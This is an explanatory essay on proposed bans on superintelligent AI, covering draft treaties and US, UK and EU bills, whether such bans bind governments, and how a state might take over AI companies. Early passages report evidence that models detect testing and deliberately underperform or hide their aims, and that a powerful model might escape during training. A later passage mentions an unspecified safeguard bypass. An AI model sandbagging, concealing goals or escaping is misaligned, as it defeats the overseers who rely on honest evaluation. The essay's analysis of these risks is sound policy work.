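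This partly supports Ball's second step. But building the system might not prove it safe either, a difficulty he did not address. Hastings-Woodhouse cites evidence that models can tell when someone is testing them and may deliberately underperform or conceal their aims. A superintelligence could behave perfectly in Ball's constrained setting and differently outside it. The experiment could also cause the catastrophe it was meant to rule out, since a sufficiently powerful model might escape before its training finished. An authorised builder would have access to the system but would still need a way to interpret its behaviour.

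Another way to avoid a single dangerous experiment would be to relax the ban gradually. Under the draft treaty, the technical body can test models trained within the limits and use the results to decide whether the limits need to change. It could raise the limit a little, study the new models and repeat the process. Someone would still have to be the first to train a model above each old limit. It need not be a government, or the same organisation each time, but the rules would have to prevent whoever went first from using that temporary permission to gain a permanent lead.

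Some people hope to shorten the process by having AI do the safety research. Scher and colleagues consider this an irresponsible gamble. They argue that an early human-level system might be too weak to solve the problem quickly, and that a stronger one would be more dangerous to build. The early system might also be untrustworthy, and people would then have to get useful research from an AI that did not share their aims.

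### Who would build it in the end

Supporters of a ban disagree about when an eventual builder should start work, and some say little about who it should be. Scher and colleagues give several possible conditions for lifting the restrictions in their treaty:

- a strong research field with a record, over years, of solving problems in making AI do what people intend
- an established consensus that the methods would work on superintelligence
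- strong controls on misuse and on the spread of the technology
- a "globally-monitored AI development project that proceeds with due caution"

World leaders could add other conditions, such as a solution to mass unemployment or to the concentration of power. Scher and colleagues leave the details open and expect that the halt could last for decades.

The project on this list could be the authorised builder that Ball predicts. If its creation is a condition for lifting the restrictions, countries would presumably have to set it up while the restrictions still applied to everyone else. The project would be "globally monitored", but that does not require global ownership. A company, a single government or a group of countries could run it while others inspected it, and Scher and colleagues do not choose between these options. An inspected project would be less dangerous than a secret one, although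 inspectors may be able to report an abuse of power but not stop it.

The rules for changing the treaty are more worrying. The draft binds governments as well as companies, but its executive council, which would at first include only the United States and China, could amend it by consensus. The council could reject other members' recommendations. Those two governments could therefore end the ban, or replace it with a joint project, against the wishes of every other country. The conditions for safety would not prevent this, because Scher and colleagues only suggest them and the treaty's text does not require them. Supporters could meet much of Ball's objection by writing the conditions into the treaty and giving more countries a vote on whether they had been met.

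ControlAI's plan, *A Narrow Path*, leaves the scientific work until its third phase. In the first, countries would pass laws and create institutions to prevent anyone from developing superintelligence for 20 years. In the second, they would build an international oversight system that could survive rivalry between states. The third would begin only once that system was in place. Humanity would then develop a science of measuring intelligence, engineering methods that make AI safe by design, and other foundations for "transformative AI under human control". This order reflects the opposite view to Ball's. ControlAI expects researchers to make progress on safety while superintelligence remains forbidden, and it wants stable institutions before anyone attempts a powerful system.

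Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis proposed in 2023 that the builder should exist from the start. Their Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC, would be the only institution permitted to develop advanced AI. Its member states would support it collectively and enforce a moratorium on everyone else. This is almost exactly the arrangement that Ball describes, though MAGIC's supporters choose it deliberately. Scher and colleagues group MAGIC with other plans for a joint global project meant to avoid a race. Pooling the work would remove one reason to hurry, but they reject such plans for now because nobody, including an international body, knows how to make advanced AI share human values.

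A later plan, *AGI Governance Through Multi-Sovereign Deterrence*, aims to limit the builder's power. An international organisation would gather most of the computing power for frontier AI in a few secure facilities and coordinate development there. Individual states would keep their own ways to stop it, from collective off-switches to, in extreme cases, intervention by one state alone. This division of power is meant to guard against tyranny by the organisation or anyone else. It would work only if states noticed an abuse in time and could still act. It could also lead to false alarms, because a state that merely suspected a rival of gaining influence over the organisation would have a reason to shut the facilities down.

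MAGIC and the later plan show that some people who fear advanced AI want an authorised builder, so Ball did not invent the idea to discredit bans. They also show that proving safety is not the only reason to want one. A government might favour a single project to end a race or share the benefits, even if scientists could learn everything they needed from weaker models.

### Rules for a single government project

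Hastings-Woodhouse sets out how an authorised builder might operate. The paper concerns a US government project to build AGI, a lower goal than superintelligence, and takes no position on whether the government should start one. It recommends that the leaders of any such project keep open the option not to build. They should measure throughout whether researchers are on course to control systems more intelligent than people, and be willing to abandon rapid development if the evidence suggests they are not.

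The paper's rules are meant to make that option real. Any member of the technical staff who feared an imminent danger could halt a training run immediately, but a longer pause would need approval from increasingly senior people. The president could also order a halt. A board of civilian technical experts, with legal authority from Congress, would decide whether work could resume. The board would also have to approve each major stage by more than a simple majority, after the technical teams had presented a safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that the next step is safe). The teams would need a safety case before training, after its first phase, before anyone used the model inside the project, and each time the model was to receive more access or computing power.

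A separate team would estimate the risk of catastrophe at each stage, so that the people managing the risk would not also be assessing it. Another team, also independent of the builders, would track rival countries' progress, because the builders might exaggerate it to justify going faster. Some Manhattan Project scientists later believed that wrong estimates of German and Soviet progress had made them less careful. A third team, outside the main project, would develop ways to verify an international agreement. If the project had to pause, the government would tell China, offer evidence of the danger where possible and begin negotiating a treaty.

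According to Hastings-Woodhouse, one clear advantage of a single project is that it could apply the same safety limits to all its work without losing ground to a less careful American company. It would still face pressure from foreign rivals, which might tempt its leaders to relax those limits.

Requiring a safety case before training recreates Ball's problem inside the project. Hastings-Woodhouse believes that researchers may be unable to produce a watertight case for a very advanced model before training it, but that the project should not proceed without one. The paper accepts that following the rules would delay AGI until there were scientific breakthroughs. An authorised builder that kept to this standard would be in much the same position as everyone else under a ban. If it relaxed the standard, it would be taking the risk that the ban was meant to prevent, and its exclusive permission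 would not make that risk smaller.

The rules also do more to prevent loss of control than to restrain the government that owns the project. The board would judge technical safety, while the political leadership would, as far as possible, decide how to use the system. Hastings-Woodhouse wants an emergency plan for an attempted coup by people inside the project, which might include shutting the project down or sending in the military. But the wider danger of concentrated power is outside the paper's scope, and a plan to send in the military offers no protection if the president is misusing the system.

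## Whether the ban binds governments as well as companies

If a legislature's ban on building superintelligence covers companies but not the state, the government can become the only authorised builder without anyone deciding that it should. The most detailed draft treaty binds governments first, but the main American bill may leave the US government free to build superintelligence.

### A treaty between governments

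The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues is a universal ban. In Article I, each party promises not to develop or deploy superintelligence "by any means", not to attempt either, and to prevent all such development within its borders and jurisdiction. The parties are states, so the first promise covers governments' own actions. International law holds a state responsible for what its army, intelligence services and ministries do. A defence ministry that began building superintelligence would therefore put its country in breach even if no company took part. The words "by any means" should also cover a government that hired a contractor abroad.

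Article IV applies the same rule to training, so the limit of 10²⁴ operations binds each government as well as everyone in its jurisdiction. The limit is ten times lower for further training of a model that existed before the treaty, which would matter if a government acquired a company's best model and wanted to improve it. The treaty's technical body may make exceptions for safety testing, and for self-driving cars, medicine and other work that its head, the Director-General, considers safe. Neither article exempts military or classified projects.

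A ministry could still claim that its system was not superintelligence. The draft defines superintelligence as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity, and nobody could safely test a system for that. The draft therefore adds a presumption that anyone who breaks the limits without authorisation is trying to create superintelligence. A general who hid a training run that exceeded the limits could not defend it by saying the model was only meant to break codes.

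Parties must also help, or at least not obstruct, reasonable efforts to prevent development in countries outside the treaty. Scher and colleagues deliberately go further than the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose nuclear-armed members promise only not to hand over their weapons or help others get them. They argue that even a single superintelligence, built anywhere, would be too many.

### What the United States and China would keep

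The United States and China would have more power than the treaty's other members. Their representatives on the executive council would set policy and the budget, appoint and dismiss the Director-General, and approve challenge inspections of sites where one party suspects another of cheating. Positive decisions by the council would require consensus, but either representative alone could veto a decision of the technical body. Other countries could join the council or take part in its debates if the existing members agreed.

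These provisions give Washington and Beijing power over what everyone else may build, though no right to build superintelligence themselves. Their inspectors must approve mid-sized training runs anywhere in the world, so a laboratory in Paris would need the consent of both governments, while one in California would not need France's. The technical body would also see the code and data for each such run, could ask for a copy of the finished model, and would share information about the runs with the two governments.

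The two governments would also have some protection from scrutiny. If approving a challenge inspection counts as a positive decision, either government could block an inspection of its own site. The other could still use its spies and satellites, which the treaty expressly allows, but most countries have nothing comparable.

Exceptions are the most likely way for the council to start building AI itself. Work that the technical body has authorised is not presumed to aim at superintelligence, even if it exceeds the training limit. Article I would still forbid superintelligence itself, but in practice two governments would decide how close an authorised project could come to it.

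Scher and colleagues defend the arrangement as realistic, arguing that no agreement would work without both the United States and China and that a small council can respond quickly when the technology changes. They compare it to the board that oversees international nuclear inspections, but that board has 35 members, so no two governments can run it alone. Under the draft, the rivalry between the two countries is everyone else's main protection. A secret project by either country would break the treaty, and an authorised project would need the other's agreement. Critics who fear a transfer of power to the state should therefore worry less about either government acting alone than about the two reaching a deal.

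### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced their bill (S. 5493 in the Senate), which they directed at companies. The announcement from Sanders's office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, presents the bill as a way to stop "AI oligarchs" from building machines that people cannot control. The sponsors cite accidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and say those companies broke promises to pause.

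Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) reports that the bill would ban superintelligence permanently and pause other advanced AI only temporarily. Dean Ball's argument that proving safety requires an authorised builder therefore has little force against the ban. A government monopoly under this bill would more likely result from its wording than from the need to prove safety.

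*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary by Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence in two ways. The first covers AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The second covers AI that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing the US government. The first definition sets a much lower bar than outperforming all humans at essentially everything, because a system that only equalled people at many tasks would meet it.

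The bill also bans less capable systems that have any one of six "precursor" traits. Reason, a libertarian magazine that published an attack on the bill, says these traits "could lead to" superintelligence. It says the first is the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, and another is the ability to get round restrictions to hack into computers. Roll Call adds the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive people, and to modify the system's own functions.

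Reason magazine objects that the bill would outlaw AI that companies already use. The sponsors' publicity supports the objection, since they said in September that current models could automate research to build smarter AI. The bill would therefore forbid much more than superintelligence, and any exemption for the government would matter as soon as the bill took effect.

A new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence would enforce the ban. Sanders and Casar want it to monitor advanced systems throughout their development and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and the destruction of any superintelligence. Offenders could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty". Reason points out that the penalties would apply to reckless violations as well as deliberate ones. The department would also have to work with the State Department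 to seek treaties banning superintelligence worldwide.

### Whether the Pentagon is a "person"

According to the bill's summary, "no person or entity" may develop or deploy superintelligence. As Reason describes the bill itself, no person may develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of the precursor traits, and the ban covers use inside the organisation that made it. Ordinary readers might take "no person" to include governments, but American judges often would not.

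Courts in the United States presume that "person" in a statute does not include the government. The Supreme Court applied this presumption in *Return Mail v. United States Postal Service* (2019). A federal law allowed a "person" to challenge certain patents before the Patent Office, and the Postal Service tried to challenge one held by a company that had accused it of infringement. The Court held, six to three, that a federal agency was not a "person" and could not bring the challenge. Congress can override the presumption by defining "person" to include the government or by otherwise making that intent clear.

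An older case gives supporters of the bill some hope. In *Nardone v. United States* (1937), federal agents tapped suspected smugglers' telephones, although a statute provided that "no person" could intercept and divulge a call without the sender's permission. The Supreme Court ruled that the statute applied to the agents. It said the presumption mainly protects the government's established prerogatives and prevents absurd results, such as applying a speed limit to a police officer chasing a criminal.

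Supporters could argue that a law meant to prevent human extinction makes no sense unless it covers everyone. Government lawyers would answer that national defence is one of the government's best-established prerogatives. Even if the supporters won in court, the ruling might do little to restrain the government. In 1940, President Franklin Roosevelt authorised wiretaps in national security cases, on the view that the Supreme Court could not have meant its ruling on wiretapping to cover grave matters of defence.

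Although the word "entity" in the summary would ordinarily include an agency, the sponsors probably had companies in mind, because the summary's penalty for entities is the corporate death penalty, which nobody could impose on the Department of Defense. Neither the summary nor the account in Reason defines "person", so it is unsettled whether the bill binds the federal government. The bill binds federal agencies if its definition names them. If it has no definition, or one that covers only individuals and private organisations, the presumption favours exempting the Pentagon.

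If a US ban applied to any "person" but not to the federal government, the Pentagon could develop superintelligence with its own staff and computers. Its contractors could not lawfully help, because federal law treats a corporation as a "person" unless the context shows otherwise. A government contract would not automatically excuse them. In *Campbell-Ewald v. Gomez* (2016), the Supreme Court held that contractors do not share the government's full immunity from lawsuits, though they have some protection when they do exactly what the government has validly told them to do.

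This would be a serious obstacle, since companies employ most of the people who know how to build advanced AI. It would also affect the Department of Energy's 17 national laboratories, which include Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore, where scientists design nuclear weapons. Contractors run all but one of the laboratories. The department owns the buildings and equipment, but the contractors employ most of the scientists, and the contractors are "persons". A government that wanted to use the laboratories would have to ask Congress for an exemption, rely on prosecutors not to bring charges, or hire the scientists directly.

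A government might be able to get around the bill by hiring a company's engineers. Civil servants and soldiers are individuals, but a court that considered their agency exempt would probably not let them be prosecuted for carrying out the agency's orders. In that case, the government could not buy superintelligence from a company, but it could legally hire the company's engineers to build it, though this transfer would be slow and awkward.

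The precursor traits make the problem harder for the sponsors. Intelligence agencies want software that can hack, and weapons laboratories may want software that helps design weapons. Officials would fight a ban that took these tools away from them, and judges might hesitate to assume that Congress intended it. But if the ban exempted the government, only the state could legally have these abilities, years before anyone built superintelligence. The sponsors could bind every agency to the ban on superintelligence and apply a looser rule to government use of lesser systems. That would give up some safety, since the traits were listed because they could lead to superintelligence.

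In November 2026, Casar also proposed a narrower law, a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement by AI, which he thought might win some Republican votes. He wants a conditional ban that would restrict the practice until people have better control of the situation. It would forbid a method, which is easier to recognise than an outcome. However, when asked how the narrow bill would work, Casar pointed to the larger one, which Reason notes mentions recursive self-improvement only once and never defines it. The narrow bill would also need to cover government laboratories. Otherwise, an agency could lawfully use the fastest known route to superintelligence after companies had stopped.

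The sponsors could fix the wording when they reintroduce the bill, by adding a definition that names federal agencies. They will have to reintroduce it if it has not passed when the current Congress ends in January 2027, and Fortune considered it unlikely to pass while Republicans control Congress.

### A British bill and a European exemption

In RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, former British defence secretary Des Browne proposes that Britain prohibit the development of superintelligence on its own soil, then assemble a coalition of states to prohibit it globally. He worries about "any actor, inside or outside the UK", and his argument that nobody could control the technology applies to the Ministry of Defence as much as to a company. But he does not discuss whether the domestic law would bind the ministry, and a ban limited to British soil would leave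 it free to fund work elsewhere.

The campaign group ControlAI has drafted a British bill that would prohibit superintelligence, restrict its precursors, create new criminal offences and require the government to seek a global ban. The group calls it a first step towards an international agreement in its *UK ASI Draft Bill*. Alex Sobel, a Labour member of Parliament, was due to introduce the bill on 8 September 2026, according to MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026). Bills of this kind, which lack government support, very rarely become law.

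Sobel told Parliament that "no company, government or individual" knows how to control superintelligent AI. But his bill might not bind the government, because British courts have their own version of the American presumption. An Act of Parliament does not bind the Crown, which includes government departments, unless it does so expressly or by necessary implication. In 2017 the UK Supreme Court held for this reason that the ban on smoking in enclosed public places and workplaces did not apply in state prisons. Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* describes the bill's main provisions but mentions none that would bind the Crown. If the bill has none, the Ministry of Defence would have a reasonable argument that the ban did not apply to it.

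The bill's definition might give the ministry a second argument. It covers AI that can seriously damage British security because of its capability to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the relevant human authorities. A minister could claim that a system under military command strengthens those authorities. The reply is that the definition depends on capability, which a superintelligence would have whether or not it currently obeyed the army. Still, it is odd for a law that is supposed to restrain the state to define the AI it covers by the danger to the state.

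The European Union already has an exemption for governments. The EU's AI Act bans some uses of AI, such as certain kinds of social scoring, and regulates many others. Article 2 excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exclusion depends on the system's purpose and applies "regardless of the type of entity" involved, so it also covers a private company working only for an army. If the company later sells the same system to hospitals, the Act applies to that use.

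The AI Act does not ban superintelligence. Its exemption for national security comes from the EU's founding treaties, which leave that area to each member state, so the European Parliament could not simply have voted to regulate every army's AI. A superintelligence ban added to the Act would have the same limit. Companies could not develop the technology for the market, but a defence ministry could still develop it, and so could a company working exclusively for the ministry. This would be easier for the state than the American arrangement, because the state would not have to hire the engineers. The member states would probably have to make a separate treaty or pass national laws to bind European armies.

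### The American atomic monopoly

The closest historical precedent for a companies-only ban is the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946. It gave a new civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, ownership of all fissionable material in the country, meaning the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a nuclear explosion. The Commission also owned the plants that produced this material, except for research facilities too small to make enough for a bomb in a reasonable time. Private owners received compensation. Inventors could no longer patent anything useful only for making fissionable material or atomic weapons.

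Congress defined "person" to include federal agencies other than the Commission, rather than leaving the word's meaning to the courts. The Commission was authorised to make atomic bombs, but the definition covered the army, so even the army needed permission to make one. The president could order the Commission to give the army that permission or to hand over finished weapons.

Companies still did much of the work. General Electric ran the plutonium plants at Hanford, Washington, and Union Carbide ran uranium plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, but both were contractors and owned neither the plants nor the product. A government that took over superintelligence could also hire companies as contractors, so their continued involvement would not prove that they were still in charge.

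Congress loosened the monopoly in 1954, mainly because it was holding back civilian nuclear power and cooperation with allies. The Soviet Union and Britain had tested atomic bombs by then, so strict secrecy protected less than it had in 1946. American officials also feared that other countries would be first to sell reactors abroad, and companies wanted to enter the business. The new Atomic Energy Act allowed companies to own and run reactors under licence and to patent civilian inventions. The government has never given up control of the weapons, and it also owned the nuclear fuel, which it leased to companies, until Congress allowed private ownership of fuel in 1964.

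That history supports the critics in one respect. Congress opened the commercial part of the technology to companies after eight years, but the state has kept the military part. Congress could treat the two differently because reactors and bombs are separate machines. A single superintelligence might be able to both design medicines and plan wars, so the government might have no separate civilian part to open to companies.

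However, the comparison fails on the point most relevant to a transfer from companies to government, because the government had already built the atomic bomb when Congress passed the 1946 Act. The law preserved a monopoly that the state had created in wartime. Today, companies have the leading AI models and most of the chips and experts. A law that merely shut those companies down would leave the government allowed to build superintelligence but without most of what it needed.

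The Act's purpose was also different, because Congress wanted the Commission to produce more weapons, whereas supporters of a superintelligence ban want nobody to have the technology. The Commission could physically guard its plutonium, but owning an AI model gives a state much less control once someone has copied the model's trained parameters or learned a better algorithm.

### Five states with nuclear weapons

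The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, allows only countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 to keep nuclear weapons. These are the United States, Russia (as successor to the Soviet Union), Britain, France and China. The other members forgo the weapons and in return are promised access to peaceful nuclear technology. Every member also undertakes to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, but the five still have their weapons more than half a century later.

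The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 parties, and Scher and colleagues note that people generally credit it with keeping the number of nuclear states lower than it might have been. But India, Pakistan and Israel obtained nuclear weapons without joining, and North Korea did so after leaving. Four failures in half a century is a fairly good record for nuclear weapons, but Scher and colleagues would consider even one unacceptable for superintelligence.

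The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty exempts five countries from its ban on nuclear weapons, and critics can reasonably cite this as proof that states bargain for exemptions. But those countries already had the bomb, and the drafters could not have persuaded them to join if the treaty had required them to disarm first. No country has a superintelligence yet, so a universal ban is easier to agree on now than it would be after one government had built one. That government would probably demand the same exemption the nuclear powers got.

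Countries that expected humans to lose control of a superintelligence would also have a stronger reason to refuse an unequal bargain that exempted some governments than they do with nuclear weapons. The five nuclear powers can generally decide whether to use their bombs, so other countries can try to deter them, but deterrence would not work on a superintelligence that nobody could control.

Some treaties have bound great powers more equally. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States and other naval powers had to scrap dozens of large warships, and a 1991 treaty required the United States and the Soviet Union to phase out more than four thousand nuclear warheads each. These precedents, which Scher and colleagues cite to defend numerical limits, show that governments will sometimes restrict their own armed forces. But each navy kept a fleet and each superpower kept thousands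 of warheads, whereas a universal ban would require governments to have none of the forbidden technology.

The protocol on blinding laser weapons is a closer match in its timing, because it was meant to stop a new kind of weapon from coming into use. It prohibits states from using lasers designed to cause permanent blindness and from transferring them to anyone. As Scher and colleagues acknowledge, it does not try to stop everyone from testing such a laser or making one by accident. Armies also lost little by giving up these lasers, since they had many other ways to win a battle. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 does forbid states from developing the weapons it covers, but the Soviet Union secretly broke it.

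### Wording that would prevent a transfer

Defining "person" to include federal agencies, the armed forces and their contractors would remove the main uncertainty in the Sanders–Casar bill. Congress has bound the government in this way before, notably in the Clean Air Act, which holds federal facilities to the same pollution rules as private ones. A British law would need a clause binding the Crown.

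The Clean Air Act also shows how a later clause can largely free the government from a law that otherwise binds it. The president can exempt a federal source of pollution for up to a year at a time, and renew the exemption, if the president finds that this is in the "paramount interest" of the country. If a ban on superintelligence had the same waiver, a president who believed the country had to win a race to build it could easily make that finding and exempt the government's own project.

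Some exemptions are harmless if they are narrow enough. The Department of Artificial Intelligence could hardly supervise the destruction of a forbidden system if its officials could not legally hold it. American law on chemical weapons avoids this problem by letting federal agencies possess such weapons "pending destruction". A similar clause for superintelligence would let officials seize a system but not use it or train it further. The clause would need a deadline, because otherwise the government could keep the system indefinitely.

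Congress could also forbid agencies to spend money on developing superintelligence. This would avoid the argument about "person", since federal officials may not spend money in ways Congress has prohibited. Since 2011, Congress has used such a rule to stop NASA from cooperating directly with the Chinese government without special approval. But spending rules often last only a year at a time, and few members of Congress see the details of classified budgets.

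Somebody must also be able to enforce the ban against the government. The Sanders–Casar bill would put the new department in the president's cabinet, alongside the Department of Defense and the Department of Justice, which prosecutes federal crimes. A president who had ordered a military project would be in charge of the officials supposed to stop it. The Clean Air Act reduces this problem by letting private citizens sue the federal government for violating it, and a ban on superintelligence could do the same. But citizens would be much less likely to learn of a classified training run than to notice smoke from a federal power plant, and the government could ask a court to dismiss their case because the evidence was a state secret.

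## How a government could take over what companies have built

A government exempt from a ban on superintelligence would still depend on companies for chips, models and staff. If the ban ended the companies' research, the government would get no better models unless it bought, hired or seized what it needed to continue the research itself.

### What would have to change hands

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry, estimates that the private sector's share of the world's AI computing capacity rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025. Government and academic laboratories ran many of the leading early machines, such as Summit at Oak Ridge in Tennessee. Public capacity has since grown by a factor of 1.8 each year, and private capacity by a factor of 2.7. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the cost of the leading systems has roughly doubled every year.

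If both growth rates held for another year, the public share would have fallen from 20% to about 14% by 2026. The 20% figure overstates any single government's share because it covers public institutions in every country, including universities. The estimate is rough because Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters*, the dataset behind it, covers sectors unevenly and could not include clusters that governments had kept secret.

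Chips are the easiest of these assets to take, since they are kept in large buildings and any owner can use them. But the companies that develop the best models often rent their computing power from cloud providers such as Amazon and Microsoft. A government that took over Anthropic would get its models and rental contracts but would need to deal with other companies to get enough data centres.

A trained model is a file of numbers, so officials could copy it and leave the original with the company. The copy would soon fall behind if development continued elsewhere. To improve it, the government would also need the training code, the data and people who understood both.

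The government cannot seize people in the same way. It could hire a company's engineers or keep the company running as a contractor, but some engineers would refuse to work for the military, and others could not get security clearances. Anthropic, for example, has foreign employees, and the United States rarely clears non-citizens. Much of what these people know is also hard for outsiders to learn. Dean Ball decided in 2026 that he could not think clearly about the leading AI companies without working inside one, and most of the officials who would run a nationalised company know less about the industry than he does.

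A ban would leave the chips and model files in place, but the research teams would start to break up as engineers found other work. A government that planned to take over would therefore do best to act early. The ban might also make chips cheaper for the government to buy, though probably not by much, since companies could still use them to run existing models.

### Buying and commandeering

The simplest way for a government to get powerful AI is to buy it. The Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, already offers its staff commercial models through a platform called GenAI.mil. *New OpenAI Hire Warns Government Monopoly on AI* (Richmond, 2026) reports that the department's 2027 budget request includes $46 billion over several years for a "sovereign AI Arsenal" and for putting advanced models on that platform. That is a large sum, but much less than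 the hundreds of billions AI companies are spending. Ordinary procurement also leaves a company free to sell the same model to everyone else.

A government could instead pay for exclusive access, or press a company into granting it. The company would still build and own the model, but the public could not use it. The government would need no new law if the company agreed, and a classified contract could keep the arrangement secret.

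The Defense Production Act of 1950, which Congress has to renew periodically, lets the president make a company accept a government contract and fulfil it before any other. It also lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities for national defence. Joe Biden used the Act in 2023 to make AI developers report on their largest training runs. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, an interview from June 2026, Ball accepts that the government could use the Act to commandeer computing power. He adds that the administration's AI Action Plan refers indirectly to the military taking over the country's data centres in a national crisis.

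Ball doubts that this will happen, because the government and the companies depend on each other. He also wants AI to spread so widely that every bank, university and industry would lose something if officials confiscated it. A ban on superintelligence would leave that protection in place for today's AI, but superintelligence itself would lack it because no bank or university would be using it.

The Act no longer allows the president to requisition property, because Congress let that power lapse in 1953. Under the Commerce Department's regulations, a supplier may also reject a priority order if the buyer will not accept its usual terms of sale. A company whose terms forbid mass surveillance could try to refuse an order on that ground, though a court might not treat such a term like a price or a delivery date.

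The Defense Production Act could weaken a ban because it protects anyone who obeys an order under the Act from damages and penalties. Government lawyers might argue that this protection covers a contractor who built superintelligence on the president's orders, even if the ban made building it a crime. A court could well decide that the ban prevailed because it would be later and more specific. Drafters could remove the doubt by stating in the ban that no order under the Act excuses a violation.

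### Part ownership and nationalisation

A government can also buy into a company. In 2025 the United States agreed to take about a tenth of the chipmaker Intel, without a seat on its board. The same year it received a single "golden share" in US Steel, which lets the president veto decisions such as closing certain plants. A larger stake therefore doesn't necessarily bring more control. By June 2026 both Trump and Bernie Sanders had talked about sharing ownership of AI companies more widely. Ball was open to giving shares to households, but not to the government.

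Nationalisation means that the government takes ownership or effective command of a company. An American president would normally need authority from Congress to do this. When Harry Truman seized most of the country's steel mills in 1952 to prevent a strike during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to do so. Woodrow Wilson was able to take control of the railways in 1917 because Congress had passed a law the year before that let him take over transport in wartime. The government ran the railways until 1920, while their owners kept the shares and received compensation. The government would also have to compensate the owners of any AI company it took, and the leading ones would be extremely expensive.

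In September 2025, US senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced a bill that would require the government to consider nationalisation. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, S. 2938 (US Congress, 2025), would set up a programme in the Department of Energy to test any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The programme would also propose options for government oversight, "including potential nationalization or other strategic measures", if superintelligence seemed likely to arise. These options would be for "preventing or managing" the development of superintelligence, so they could include a government project as well as a ban.

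The department would send Congress a plan within 360 days and update it every year, but the bill itself would not nationalise anything. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. Under another provision, developers would have to hand over their code, training data and model parameters sooner, whenever the department needed them for the tests, or pay at least $1 million a day. The bill sets no deadline for the department to delete its copies and no rule on whether other agencies could see them.

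The department that would hold this material also owns the laboratories that design nuclear weapons. Hawley and Blumenthal want to protect the public from dangerous AI, and testers do need access to the models. But their bill would give the government trained models and the code and data behind them, which are among the hardest things for it to make itself. Neither this bill nor any of the other routes requires a ban. A government that wants to take over AI companies can try while they are still building, when it could take more from them than it could under a ban.

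### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In 2026 the US government had several disputes with AI companies over who could use their models. The first began with a June 2024 contract in which Anthropic agreed to supply its model Claude to the Pentagon for classified work. The contract barred the military from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that find and kill people with no human involvement. The Trump administration expanded the contract in July 2025 and kept both restrictions.

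Ball told Yascha Mounk what happened next, in *Dean Ball on Who Should Control AI*. That autumn Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Pentagon, decided the terms were too restrictive and tried to renegotiate them. Anthropic conceded some points but not these two. In early 2026 the Pentagon cancelled the contract and declared the company a "supply chain risk", which restricts military contractors from using Claude. Officials usually reserve that label for companies such as Huawei, which the Chinese state effectively controls.

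Ball also explained why the condition on surveillance mattered. American agencies may buy personal data from commercial vendors, and analysing it does not legally count as surveillance. The cost of paying analysts to study the data used to protect most people. AI removes most of that cost, which gives a government a strong motive to want a model without conditions.

In this case, the public kept access to Claude while the Pentagon was phasing it out. By June, Ball thought the Pentagon might stop using Anthropic's products entirely within about a year. But the National Security Agency (NSA), which is part of the Pentagon, still had a contract and had reportedly respected both conditions. Other agencies carried on as before. Anthropic challenged the label in court and, in June, was waiting for a federal appeals court to rule.

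The dispute shows how a government can pressure a company without taking anything from it. The Pentagon also had another supplier. OpenAI signed its own contract for classified work the day after the government acted against Anthropic, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. A government with several competing suppliers can punish one and buy from another, but it would lose that advantage if a ban stopped them all from developing better models.

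### The June order and the withdrawal of two models

In April 2026, Anthropic announced that a new model called Mythos was unusually good at hacking. The administration responded with the June executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), asking companies to give the government early access to advanced models. The order gives much of the work to the intelligence services. Agencies must develop a classified test of hacking ability, and the director of the NSA decides which models are good enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". Until then, a civilian standards office had run most of the government's testing, according to Lawfare, a publication on national security law.

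Under the order, the government may have a covered model for up to 30 days before the company releases it to "other trusted partners", whom officials help select. The order sets no limit on how long those partners may have the model before the public does, so the public could wait much longer than 30 days.

The order's disclaimer of compulsory licensing applies only to the section on testing, and another part of the order preserves the powers that agencies already have under other laws. Ten days later, the administration used one of those powers.

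On 12 June, the US government used export control laws to order Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) explains that the order also covered foreigners inside the United States, including the company's own employees. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers to make sure it complied. It understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards, but said the method had exposed only minor software flaws, which other public models could also find.

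Anthropic's statement mentions no exception for government customers. The directive did not itself bar American officials, so an agency could lawfully have kept access if Anthropic had been able to provide it separately. No public evidence shows that any agency did so in the first two weeks. On 26 June the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 for selected government organisations. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) reports that the government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Anthropic began restoring public access the next day.

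For a few days, some officials could use a model that the administration had made unavailable to everyone else. This is the clearest example in 2026 of what critics fear, but it was brief and covered only one of the two models. Bove (2026) called the settlement a fragile truce in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

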